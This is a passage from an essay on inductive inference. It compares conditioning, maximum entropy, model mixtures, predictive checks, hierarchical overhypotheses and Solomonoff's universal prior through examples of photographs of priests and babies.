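Jaynes thought that the critics could not condition on a statement that fixes the expected value of a distribution, because such a statement describes the distribution and is not an event. He thought Bayes' theorem should be used for the results of a series of tosses, which are an event. Caticha (2003), in *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, made the same distinction, using Bayes' theorem for data and maximum entropy for constraints, and held that the two methods agree in the special cases where the same information can count as both.

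Skyrms reached a related position in *Updating, supposing, and maxent* (1987). He argued that maximum entropy is reasonable as a rule for supposing, which moves from one set of chances to another, but fails the usual standards of coherence over time as a general rule for revising opinions. For example, we can ask what the chances of a fair three-sided die would be if its average were 2.5, and answer with the distribution that departs least from fairness. Our present probability for a 2 need not equal the average of the answers to many such questions, because we don't expect to learn that any of the suppositions is true, so Friedman and Shimony's argument doesn't apply.

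Limiting maximum entropy to hypothetical questions or to the choice of a starting point removes the conflict, but it fits poorly with Cox's theorem, whose appeal was that it covers every statement that is either true or false. "The long-run average of this die is 2.5" is such a statement. A reasoner can find it more or less plausible, and can later learn it from a trustworthy source. By Cox's rules, the plausibility of rolling a 2 given that statement should already have a value, constrained by the reasoner's other plausibilities. Jaynes could say that the statement concerns a frequency rather than an expected value, but his solution to the dice problem moved directly from one to the other.

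### One rule for both kinds of information

Caticha later went further and treated both methods as cases of a single rule. The rule starts from a prior q and picks the distribution p that satisfies the new constraints and has the smallest *relative entropy*:

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This quantity is zero when p and q are the same, and grows as p moves away from q. If q is uniform, minimizing it is the same as maximizing Shannon's entropy. If the constraint is that some event has probability 1, minimizing it preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the outcomes in that event, which is the same as conditioning on the event. For example, learning that the three-sided die did not show a 1 changes the probabilities from 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 to 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

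Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, reaches the same rule by changing Jaynes's requirements for the robot. Toda drops the requirement that the robot agree with common sense and instead requires it to change its probabilities as little as its information allows, measuring each change by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. Conditioning and maximum entropy both follow from these requirements. But Toda assumes from the start that plausibilities are probabilities, which is what Cox set out to prove, so the derivation doesn't rely on Cox's theorem.

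The two methods share a formula but are not interchangeable. In Seidenfeld's example, a reasoner who first imposes an average of 3.5 and then learns that the toss was even assigns 1/3 to each even face. Another who does this in the opposite order assigns 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22 to faces 2, 4 and 6. Both minimized relative entropy correctly at each step. To choose between them, we have to know whether the average of 3.5 describes the die in general or this particular toss. Sergio Davis (2015) reports in *Exponential Family Models from Bayes' Theorem under Expectation Constraints* that Bayesian updating on expected values gives exactly the maximum entropy results without any mention of entropy. That can't be true for every prior, since the flat prior over biases gives a different answer.

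Caticha answers Friedman and Shimony by distinguishing what a person might know about the constraint. They may know that the average is the quantity that matters for this die, with or without knowing its value, or they may know the value without knowing whether it matters. Someone who knows neither has no constraint and should give each face a probability of 1/3. Averaging the maximum entropy solutions over all possible averages is a mistake for this last person, because it singles out the average as the quantity that matters. If we relabelled the faces so that 1 counted as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1, the same procedure would give the face marked 1 a probability below 1/3.

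On this account, a probability of less than 1/3 for a 2 is correct for someone who knows that the average is what matters but doesn't know its value. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, and we can reproduce the lower probability by conditioning. Suppose three relabellings of the faces are equally likely to be the one that matters, and all values of the relevant average are equally probable. Each face then has a probability of 0.24 under one relabelling and 0.38 under the other two, which averages to 1/3. Learning that the ordinary average is the one that matters lowers the probability of a 2 from 1/3 to 0.24, even before we learn its value.

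The repair requires a prior over which features of a die might matter, and that prior depends on knowledge about dice, like Jaynes's knowledge of how a maker hollows out the spots. Caticha says that the relevant quantity has to be found case by case. His rule therefore provides a single method of revision, but its user has to supply the prior and judge which constraints are relevant. For the priests, the relevant quantity might be the fraction of men or whether the office is open to both sexes, and the rule doesn't determine which.

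### Letting conditioning give way

Williamson argues that when maximum entropy and conditioning conflict, conditioning is at fault, though most participants in this debate have assumed the opposite. He goes through Seidenfeld's four conditions and claims that whenever one of them fails, maximizing entropy again gives a better answer than conditioning.

When the evidence is not among the statements that already have probabilities, someone who conditions has to add it and invent a "prior" after the fact. Williamson imagines someone who gives a patient a probability of 1/2 of having cancer and wants to raise it to 0.99 for no good reason. They can add the statement that the moon is not made of blue cheese, declare that the probability of cancer given this statement was 0.99 all along, and condition on it. If conditioning allows this, it puts little constraint on what anyone can believe. The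 objection also applies to some extent to Skyrms's enlarged space, since the reasoner could choose the enlargement to get the answer they want.

Another of Williamson's cases, from a 1990 paper by Fahiem Bacchus and colleagues, involves evidence that does more than rule possibilities out. A person knows that Peterson is Scandinavian and then learns that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes. If the person's prior gives "Peterson is a Swede" a probability of 0.5 conditional on that evidence, conditioning yields 0.5, though 0.8 seems plainly right. Williamson imposes the 0.8 directly as a constraint. He grants that someone who uses conditioning could add a rule requiring the prior to match known frequencies, which would make the two methods agree here. So the example is better evidence that conditioning needs a sensible prior, which its supporters already knew, than that conditioning is wrong.

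Setting conditioning aside also allows Williamson's method of learning from a sample, which uses the observations to constrain the probability of the next case. After a hundred ravens have been observed and all were black, the probability that the next one is black must be close to 1, and the conditional probability of 1/2 that maximum entropy gave beforehand is no longer used.

David Lewis's betting argument counts against any announced rule other than conditioning. Williamson accepts that it is valid but replies that such arguments would count against every rule, including conditioning. If everyone knows that the coming evidence will not count against some statement, he argues, a bookmaker can buy a bet on it from a person today and sell it back tomorrow at the same price or a higher one, whatever rule the person follows. But by the averaging rule, a person who plans to condition and knows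 that the probability cannot fall must also be certain that it won't rise, so the bookmaker makes nothing. The reasoner with the three-sided die is not protected in this way, because maximum entropy lets the probability of a 2 fall but never rise.

Williamson's reply gives up the most of any reply, because P(H | E) no longer determines what a person should believe after learning E. A prior model therefore stops being a plan for responding to evidence. The viewer could start from Model B for both the priests and the babies, since its failure to generalize would not affect later beliefs. The viewer would then face Davis's choice when deciding how three photographs of men should constrain beliefs about the next priest, and how three photographs of boys should constrain beliefs about the next baby.

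## Letting the data choose between the models

Most Bayesians would rather keep conditioning and apply it to the choice of model too. A viewer who is unsure whether Model A or Model B suits the photographs can give each model a probability and update it by conditioning on the photographs. If this worked, nobody would have to choose the model in advance.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on model A against model B after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the *Bayes factor*. The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence under A divided by its probability under B.

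### The Bayes factor for a run of males

Under Model A, with its lumps of probability at "all male" and "all female", the probability of k male photographs in a row is p + (1 − 2p)/(k+1). Under Model B, where each person's sex is a separate coin toss, it is 2^−k. So

Bayes factor = [p + (1 − 2p)/(k+1)] / 2^−k

With p = 0.1, this gives:

| Male photographs seen | Probability under Model A | Probability under Model B | Bayes factor |
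|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.00098 | 177 |
| 20 | 0.138 | 0.00000095 | 145,000 |

The first photograph favors neither model, and three photographs favor Model A only slightly. After that, the probability under Model A levels off while the probability under Model B keeps halving, so each further photograph nearly doubles the factor in favor of Model A.

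Nothing in the formula refers to priests or babies. The photographs show the same run of males in both experiments, so the Bayes factor is the same too. A viewer who starts both experiments with the same odds on the models must therefore end both with the same conclusions. The table shows the probability that everyone in the class is male, for three starting points:

| Initial probability of Model A | After 3 photographs | After 10 | After 20 |
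|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One in a million | 0.0000008 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |

The top row looks reasonable for the priests and the bottom row for the babies. But to get both results, the viewer has to know beforehand that Model A is likely to be right for priests and very unlikely to be right for babies. Conditioning replaces the choice of a model with the choice of prior odds for the models.

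For the babies, the photographs even favor the wrong model. Davis remarks that in a mixture of the two models, the probability of the wrong one rapidly goes to zero once a sample arrives. This is true for the priests, where Model B is wrong, but a run of boys favors Model A just as strongly as a run of male priests does. A typical sample of births would include girls and favor Model B, but the evidence would build slowly. Six boys and five girls favor Model B by 3.4 to 1, and 510 boys in 1,000 births by only about 26 to 1, because Model A's even spread also makes such samples fairly probable.

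### Suspecting the experimenter

Few people shown photographs of twenty Brazilian boys in a row would conclude that only boys are now born in Brazil. Davis expects the subject to decide fairly soon that the sample is not random. If the experimenter insists that it is, he expects the subject to decide that the experimenter is "either lying, mistaken, or insane". We can add this suspicion as a third model, the *selection hypothesis*, in which someone picked the photographs to show only males. Under this model, any run of males has a probability of 1.

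Suppose the viewer initially gives the selection hypothesis a probability of one in a million and Model B nearly all the rest. Each photograph of a boy doubles the odds in favor of selection. The two hypotheses are about equally probable after 20 photographs, and after 30 the odds in favor of selection are about 1,000 to 1.

Suppose Model A also has a prior probability of one in a million. Its Bayes factor against the selection hypothesis never favors it, since no model can give the photographs a probability above 1. As the run of boys grows, selection becomes almost ten times as probable as Model A. The probability that every baby was a boy rises toward 1/11 but no higher, unless there are millions of photographs, so many that an experimenter selecting boys would be running out of them.

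Jaynes describes the same effect in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook. In his example, a woman in a telepathy experiment guessed cards correctly 9,410 times in 37,100 trials, when chance would give about 7,420. The probability of doing so well by luck is extremely small, yet Jaynes did not come to believe in telepathy. Error or deception by someone involved would explain the results just as well, and he considered that much more probable to begin with. More impressive results would not have helped to persuade him, because they would also have raised the probability of deception.

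The priest example turns out differently from the baby example only because the starting odds differ. If Model A starts at 0.9 and selection at one in a million, the photographs can raise the odds of selection against Model A by at most a factor of ten, which leaves selection at about one in 100,000. The viewer therefore still trusts the experimenter, even though the photographs of the priests are just as one-sided as those of the babies.

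Jaynes also describes a method from the statistician I. J. Good for finding such small starting probabilities. People have little feeling for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, so Good had them imagine how much evidence would leave them perplexed. A viewer who would be torn between chance and trickery after ten boys gives trickery a prior of about one in a thousand, or one in a million if it would take twenty. This is a sensible way to measure an opinion, but it works backwards from the viewer's reaction to the evidence, which is how Davis built Models A and B.

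### Davis's objections to mixing models

Davis grants that an overarching model, with probability q on Model A and the rest on Model B, can "explain" the choice between them, but finds this unsatisfying for two reasons. The mixture is plainly built after the fact. It also becomes more complicated the less a person knows, so someone who knows very little needs a "horrific" mixture of many models, with a largely arbitrary probability for each. This seems backwards, because subjective probability was supposed to describe reasoning with limited information.

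A Bayesian can reply that uncertainty about models is part of a person's state of knowledge and should be represented like any other uncertainty. A meteorologist who can't tell which of two storm systems will arrive first has a more complicated forecast than one who can, but people don't usually treat that complexity as an objection to forecasting.

A mixture of only two models isn't very complicated either. Both models are exchangeable, so mixing them just produces another distribution over the fraction of males. If q = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the new prior puts 0.05 on "all male", 0.05 on "all female" and 0.5 on independent tosses of a fair coin, and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other fractions. It has one more adjustable number than Model A.

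This answers the complaint about complexity better than the complaint about arbitrariness. The mixture is a prior model like any other, and q has the same standing in it as p. The viewer could put a further distribution over q, but averaging over q would again give a single prior. However many levels the viewer adds, the photographs of priests and babies lead to different conclusions only if some number at some level was different beforehand.

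### How much the details of a model matter

The Bayes factor also depends on choices made inside Model A:

| Value of p | 3 photographs | 10 photographs | 20 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 93 | 50,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 177 | 145,000 |
| 1/3 | 3.3 | 372 | 366,000 |
| 1/2 | 4.0 | 512 | 524,000 |

After three photographs, even the largest possible p only doubles the factor. After twenty, p matters more, but the data overwhelmingly favor every version of Model A over Model B. The top row also shows why evidence for Model A is not the same as evidence for "all priests are male". With p = 0, Model A becomes the flat prior, under which the general law stays extremely improbable however strongly the data favor the model over Model B.

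Other details can strongly affect the comparison while barely affecting predictions. Suppose we use the 510 boys in 1,000 births to compare Model B with two other models, a wide one that spreads probability evenly over all fractions of boys and a narrow one that spreads it evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. After these data, the wide and narrow models both give the next baby a probability of 0.51 of being a boy, and their other predictions are nearly the same. But the data favor Model B over the wide model by about 21 to 1 and over the narrow one by only about 4 to 1, because the wide model put four fifths of its probability on fractions that the data then ruled out.

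The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi regard this sensitivity as a serious defect of the method. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), they prefer to build a larger model that contains two models as special cases, rather than choose between the two or average over them. They call this continuous model expansion.

For the photographs, the prediction rule that Johnson and Carnap found has an adjustable number c that covers everything from a population all of one sex (c near 0) to Model B (very large c). The viewer could treat c as unknown and estimate it. But after three photographs, a run of males from one population favors c = 0 over c = 1 by at most a factor of two, and the evidence is again the same for priests and babies. To learn c, the viewer would need samples from many populations.

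### When the data overwhelm the prior

Supporters of Bayesian methods often answer worries about priors by pointing out that enough data will lead people with different priors to agree. Between Models A and B, this happens quickly. With p = 0.1, a viewer who starts at 1,000 to 1 against Model A comes to favor it after 13 male photographs. At a million to one it takes 23, and at a billion to one it takes 33. But this doesn't help a viewer who has seen only three photographs.

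Letting the data choose also doesn't help a viewer who gave the right model a probability of zero, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. Jaynes considered a Mr. Smith who might be able to guess every number that another person writes down. He thought it would be "too dogmatic" for his robot to give this a probability of zero, because no evidence could then change that probability. A viewer who considers only Model B likewise gives zero probability to every way in which one priest's sex could be evidence about another's.

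Gelman and Shalizi doubt that anyone can give some probability to every possible model. However many models they write down, they always find others they hadn't thought of, and in social science they have never seen a model that came close to the whole truth. Adding "none of the above" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because conditioning requires a probability for the data under each entry, and "none of the above" doesn't specify one. Suppose the viewer of the babies gives "none of the above" a probability of 0.01 and Model B the rest, and then sees twenty boys. If the photographs are as improbable under "none of the above" as under Model B, the probability of "none of the above" stays at 0.01. If they are certain under it, that probability rises to 0.9999.

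When the truth is not on the list, conditioning still favors some entries over others. Gelman and Shalizi give an approximation for the probability of an entry θ after n observations:

P(θ | data) ≈ P(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*))

Here d(θ) measures how far θ is from the true process. It is the average amount, per observation, by which the log of the true probability exceeds the log of the probability under θ. The smallest such distance on the list is d*. The probability of everything on the list except the closest approximation therefore shrinks exponentially.

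For example, if the true share of boys among births is 0.51, Model B's distance from the truth is about 0.0002, so it loses a factor of about 2.7 for every 5,000 births. It still beats Model A in a sample of 1,000, but 51,000 boys in 100,000 births would favor Model A by about 1.5 million to one. Model A wins even though it initially gave an all-boy year a one in ten chance, because its even spread includes 0.51 and its predictions are excellent by then.

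In a worse case, a coin is fair but the reasoner considers only a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so an excess of 32 heads multiplies the odds by about 430,000. An imbalance of that size is ordinary in 1,000 tosses, and later tosses will eventually reverse it. The reasoner will therefore spend most of the time nearly certain of one wrong hypothesis or the other, and will switch between them again and again.

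A reasoner who only conditions can't notice this. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a reasoner's beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1. But that probability comes from the reasoner's own prior. As Gelman and Shalizi point out, someone whose list omits the truth still expects the theorem to apply and assigns zero probability to the data that would prove otherwise.

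### Checking a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is to test the model itself against the data. In a *posterior predictive check*, the statistician fits the model to the data, uses the fitted model to simulate new data sets of the same size, and checks whether the real data resemble the simulated ones. Graphs are usually the best way to compare them. The statistician can also choose a number T that summarizes some feature of the data and calculate how often the simulations produce a value at least as extreme as the real one.

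If a viewer with Model B has seen twenty boys, T could be the number of boys. Each simulation is still twenty tosses of a fair coin, and about one in a million gives all boys. The viewer can conclude that something is wrong with the model without thinking of Model A, the selection hypothesis or any other alternative.

A check can also reveal a fault that a whole family of priors shares, which conditioning alone would never do. Suppose men and women alternate perfectly in twenty photographs of priests. Every exchangeable prior makes all 184,756 orders of ten men and ten women equally probable, and only two of those orders alternate throughout. If the check counts changes from one sex to the other, every such prior gives the observed count of 19 a probability below 1 in 92,000.

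Gelman and Shalizi's example concerns income and voting in the United States. Their model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. They let the effect vary and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they added ethnic groups, the improved model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

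In a 2013 blog post, Gelman credits Jaynes's analysis of a die with showing him how to build a model from physical principles, find data that contradict it, and expand it. He adds that he uses checks only to look for problems in a model he already wants to use, not to infer one.

The final step, replacing the model, is not conditioning, because conditioning only redistributes probability among possibilities the prior already contains, and the new model was not among them. Lewis's bookmaker could profit from someone who announced the replacement in advance. Under Model B, the probability of a twenty-first boy given twenty boys is 1/2, but a viewer who plans to drop Model B at that point plans to use a different number. The viewer could avoid the loss by building the plan into the prior, which would make the prior a mixture of models again, but only if they had already thought of the new model.

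Checking the model against the photographs alone doesn't distinguish the priests from the babies either. Suppose we fit Model A to twenty males and simulate twenty more people. The simulated people are all male about 87% of the time, so the real photographs look ordinary and Model A passes in both experiments. Gelman and Shalizi, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, warn that passing a test means little unless the test would probably have caught the error, and this one would not have.

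### Bayesian replies

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that a reasoner needs checks to escape from the initial list of models, but objects to rejecting a model without an alternative. He generated 50 data points from a curve with occasional extreme values and fitted a straight line to them. The bend was obvious to the eye. But when he chose a test statistic T that measured upward curvature, data simulated from the fitted line matched or exceeded the real value of T about 12% of the time, which is not rare enough to reject the line. He then added a curvature term to the model and estimated it by ordinary Bayesian methods. The estimate was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, well above zero.

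Kruschke also produced the opposite mistake, in which a check rejects a true model. He searched the data for an odd pattern in the extreme values and designed a T to fit it. Only 3% of simulations matched it, so the usual standard would reject the model that had generated the data. He concludes that a check should end with Bayesian estimation of an expanded model. This is good advice once someone has thought of the expansion. Kruschke suggests that even noticing a pattern may be a kind of Bayesian inference by the brain, with a prior over the patterns it can perceive. If so, the check still depends on a prior, which is harder to inspect because it is in the statistician's brain.

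In *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) want to keep probabilities of hypotheses at the center of inference, while checking whether the models are good enough for conclusions about the real world. They object to Gelman and Shalizi's view that a prior is a device for stabilizing estimates and need not express anyone's beliefs. If the prior isn't a real probability distribution, it is unclear what data simulated from it mean, so a mismatch with the real data is less informative.

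Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, concede that they have no general rule for how large a discrepancy must be before it matters, and that choosing a model for its fit changes the statistical properties of the whole procedure in ways they don't know. In their philosophy, they write, "neither model building nor model checking is fully formulated". They defend leaving both steps open by arguing that serious applied work includes them anyway.

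### Bayesian workflow

Researchers have since tried to describe those open steps in more detail. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, distinguish inference, the calculation of conditional probabilities, from the broader process of building, checking, comparing and improving models. They expect an analyst to fit a series of models and regard the hopelessly wrong ones as unavoidable steps toward a useful one. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), a blog post about the book *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026), recommends simulating data from one model and fitting another to see what happens. In *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics* (2024), Gelman argues that it is good that Bayesian inference can give ridiculous answers, because they alert the analyst to a faulty model.

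One tool from this work, the *prior predictive check*, does distinguish the priesthood example from the birth example. The analyst simulates data from the model before seeing any real data and asks whether the results are believable. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes this as a test of the model's consistency with expert knowledge. If we simulate Brazilian births from Model A with p = 0.1, one year in ten has only boys, one in ten has only girls, and only 16% of years have between 40% and 60% boys. These results are not believable, so we would reject the model. The same simulations, relabelled as priesthoods, look reasonable to someone who knows that some religious offices admit only one sex.

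The two sets of simulations are identical, so the verdicts differ only because the person judging them knows something about births and religious offices. That person also has to look at the right feature. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues warn in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) that common plots can mislead when their hidden assumptions don't suit the data. For example, a chart of only the average share of boys would not reveal the problem with Model A, since the average is one half.

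Recent papers still leave the choice of model to the analyst. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) reduces the workflow to setting up a model, computing the posterior, evaluating the fit and starting again if necessary, and calls setting up the model the modeller's job. *Quantifying Evidential Rigor in Meta-Analytic Corpora* (2026) uses Bayes factors to assess whole collections of studies, but notes that they do not remove the need for model checking or "substantive judgment". Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues observed in 2020 that almost all analysts get their initial model by adapting one already used for a similar problem. To do this, the person with the photographs has to decide which other problems are similar.

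## Where knowledge of the situation could enter

Someone looking at photographs of priests has usually come across other occupations, many of which consisted almost entirely of one sex. Someone looking at photographs of babies has come across other groups of babies, which included both sexes. If this experience counts as evidence about a new occupation or a new group of babies, conditioning on it might lead to a suitable prior model in each case.

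### Learning from earlier populations

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this kind of learning in 1955 with bags of marbles. Suppose we empty several bags from a stack and find that some hold only black marbles and the others only white ones. If we then draw one black marble from a new bag, we can be fairly confident that the whole bag is black, even though one marble is normally weak evidence about the rest of its bag. The earlier bags support what Goodman called an *overhypothesis*, that every bag in the stack is uniform in color.

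Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a reasoner can learn overhypotheses by conditioning. Their model has several levels. At the lowest level, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles. One level up, two numbers describe the stack: β is the average proportion of black marbles, and α controls how much the bags differ. If α is small, nearly every bag is close to uniform. If α is large, every bag has roughly the same mix. Given α and β, the probability that the next marble from a bag is black, after k black marbles among n, is

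(k + αβ)/(n + α)

The top level of the model is a prior over α and β. In one simulation, Kemp and colleagues gave the model data from ten all-white and ten all-black bags, followed by one black marble from a new bag. The model's estimate for the proportion of black marbles in the new bag was 0.99. When they fixed α and β in advance, the estimate was 0.75, because the earlier bags could no longer affect it.

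The earlier evidence has to include more than one observation from the same group. With 64 marbles to draw, the best way to learn that bags are uniform is to take two from each of 32 bags. Drawing one from each of 64 bags provides no evidence about α, because a single marble can't show whether its bag is uniform. Similarly, someone who has met only one member of each of many occupations has no evidence about whether the members of an occupation tend to be all of one sex.

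### A small case with occupations and births

Let β be 1/2, so that the model treats the sexes alike. The formula then becomes the Johnson–Carnap rule, (k + c)/(n + 2c), with c equal to half of α. Suppose the reasoner considers only three values of c and gives each a probability of 1/3. The table shows how well each value predicts a sample of ten people:

| Value of c | Probability of ten men | Probability of five men and five women in a given order |
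|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.00007 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.00036 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 0.00095 |

The reasoner has already seen ten people from each of six occupations, of whom 10, 10, 10, 0, 9 and 4 were men. Conditioning on these samples raises the probability of c = 0.1 to 0.97 and leaves 0.03 for c = 1. The reasoner has also seen ten babies from each of six birth cohorts, of whom 5, 5, 5, 4, 6 and 7 were boys. Conditioning on these samples gives c = 100 a probability of 0.99 for birth cohorts.

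Now the reasoner sees photographs from a new occupation with 400,000 members and from a new cohort of five million babies:

| Males seen so far | Occupation: next one male | Occupation: all male | Births: next one male | Births: all male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.00000006 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.0000001 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.0000004 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.00003 |

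For the first few photographs, this reasoner behaves much like someone who uses Model A for the priests and Model B for the babies. But the reasoner started with the same prior over c for both, so the difference comes entirely from the earlier samples. This improves on mixing Models A and B, where the viewer had to start with different odds for priests and babies.

The match is imperfect. After ten men, the probability that everyone in the occupation is male is 0.34, compared with 0.58 under Model A with p = 0.1. This is because the curves in this family have no lump of probability at exactly "all male", and many occupations they describe have a handful of women among thousands of men. To learn laws without exceptions faster, the reasoner would have to include "closed to one sex" as a separate possibility. The 0.68 for births is due to the small amount of earlier data, which didn't quite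 rule out c = 1. More cohorts would bring it closer to one half.

### Which populations belong together

The calculation relied on sorting the earlier samples into occupations and births. If the reasoner had treated all twelve as samples from populations of a single kind, c = 1 would have had a probability above 0.99. After three photographs of males, the probability that the next person is male would then be 0.80, whether the population was priests or babies.

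Kemp and colleagues extended their model to also learn which populations belong to the same kind. Its prior covers every way of sorting the populations into kinds and favors sortings with few kinds. Each new population joins an existing kind with probability proportional to the number of populations already in it, or starts a new kind with probability proportional to a small fixed weight.

In our example, the twelve samples are about 1,200 times as probable if occupations and births are separate kinds as if everything is one kind. But with the weight that Kemp and colleagues used, the prior favors a single kind over this particular split by about 5,500 to 1, so the single kind remains more probable by between four and five to one. If we considered only the sexes, the data would also favor moving the occupation with four men out of ten into the births' group.

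Other features can help. Suppose the reasoner also records whether someone else has to admit people to a group, which is true of all six occupations and none of the birth cohorts. If each kind starts with a flat prior for how common this feature is, the split becomes more than fifty times as probable as the single kind. The reasoner can also use the feature to decide which kind the priests belong to before seeing any photographs. But the reasoner had to think of recording admission rather than, say, whether the group's name begins with a P.

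The regress continues at the next level up. The reasoner could learn which features matter from many earlier classifications, but that would require a prior over ways of classifying. Kemp and colleagues accept this and write that they do not claim overhypotheses can be "generated out of thin air". They hope the prior at the top can be simple enough that nobody objects to it. This hope is reasonable, since equal probabilities for three values of c are much easier to accept than a direct choice between Models A and B. Still, a reasoner who gave c = 0.1 a probability of zero could never have learned that occupations tend to be all of one sex.

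### Weighting hypotheses by program length

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 what could serve as a top-level prior for every subject at once. The proposal uses a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. Imagine feeding it random bits, each a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The chance that these bits begin with a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. Solomonoff's prior probability for data beginning with x is the total chance of hitting a program whose output begins with x:

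M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

The sum covers the shortest sufficient programs, so that a program with irrelevant bits added at the end doesn't count again. (Some programs stop printing at some point, so the probabilities can sum to slightly less than 1.)

Hutter (2007) argues for this prior in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. Up to a constant factor, it equals a mixture of all the hypotheses that a computer can describe, including probabilistic ones, each weighted by 2^−K. Here K is the hypothesis's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A ten-bit hypothesis gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a twenty-bit one about one in a million. The prior therefore favors simple hypotheses without ruling out complicated ones.

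The main argument for the prior is a limit on its errors. Suppose a program of K bits generates the true sequence. Then M gives every initial stretch of that sequence a probability of at least 2^−K. This probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to each correct symbol in turn. Let q be one of those probabilities. Since 1 − q is never larger than −ln q, adding up the shortfalls gives

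Σ (1 − q) ≤ K ln 2

For a 100-bit program, the shortfalls sum to at most 69, however long the sequence runs. M therefore eventually gives almost every next symbol a probability close to 1. If the true process is random, a similar limit applies to the distance between M's probabilities and the true ones. Hutter measures this distance by squaring the difference between the square roots of the two probabilities for each possible symbol and adding up the results. The expected total over all time is again at most K ln 2, where K is now the complexity of the true process. No other reasonable prior can improve on this by more than a constant.

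The universal prior also allows a reasoner to learn general laws. Wrinch and Jeffreys added lumps of probability for general laws, whereas Hutter would add one at every proportion that a program can compute, with the largest at simple proportions such as 0, 1 and 1/2. The prior therefore includes both the general laws in Model A and the fair coin in Model B.

On its own, however, the prior gives the same answer for priests and babies, because three male photographs produce the same string of symbols in both experiments. Hutter's solution is to include what the reasoner already knows, either before the data or as a separate input to the machine. Given an encyclopedia, a program might need only a few more bits to describe an all-male priesthood but a great many to describe a year without baby girls. In principle, this is the kind of difference Davis was looking for.

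### How much depends on the machine

Program lengths depend on the machine, just as an ordinary program's length depends on its programming language. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing machines alters complexities by at most a constant number of bits. But a few bits matter a lot in a short experiment. Suppose that the program for "all male" is b bits longer than the one for a fair coin. "All male" then starts with odds of 2^b to 1 against it, and each photograph of a male halves those odds. If a change of machine adds twenty bits to b, the viewer needs twenty more photographs to reach the same conclusion.

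*Grue* causes the same trouble here. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that a "gruesome" machine could make ten zeros followed by endless ones simpler than endless zeros. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) grants that when the data string is short, we can always choose a machine that predicts whatever we like. It recommends putting prior knowledge, ideally all of science, in front of the data, so that the string is long and the choice of machine hardly matters.

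This works if we choose a machine first and then let the data grow. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that for any given string, however long, we can find two machines on which its complexity differs by as much as we like. So the encyclopedia helps only if we have already agreed to use a reasonably natural machine. Most people would agree to that, but the mathematics does not define "natural".

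A second difficulty is that no computer can calculate the universal prior. The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam made against Carnap in 1963. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, we can build a sequence by always writing down the symbol to which the method gives the lower probability, or either symbol if there is a tie. A computer can generate this sequence, because it can run the method, but the method never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2. If the method is Model B, every step is a tie, so we can make the sequence all male, and Model B will still give "male" a probability of 1/2 at every step.

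Supporters answer that we can use Solomonoff's prior as a "gold standard" and approximate it, for instance by limiting how long each program may run. Neth objects that relying on approximations undermines their answer to the problem of choosing a machine. Under the exact priors, people with different machines almost certainly come to agree as the data accumulate. Computable approximations lose this guarantee, because each must give some computable sequence a probability of zero, and these sequences may differ between approximations. Two people with different approximations could even move toward complete disagreement as they saw the same data.

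Sterkenburg adds that every computable method counts as an approximation of the universal prior for some choice of machine and limits. Models A and B both qualify, so the advice to approximate the universal prior doesn't favor either. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to accept that any method we can use has restrictive assumptions, and to think hard about which ones suit the problem. For the photographs, someone would have to think about priests and babies.

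### Facts about the domain

The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a general rule. According to his *material theory of induction*, proposed in 2003, facts about a subject determine which inferences are good in that subject, and no rule of induction applies everywhere.

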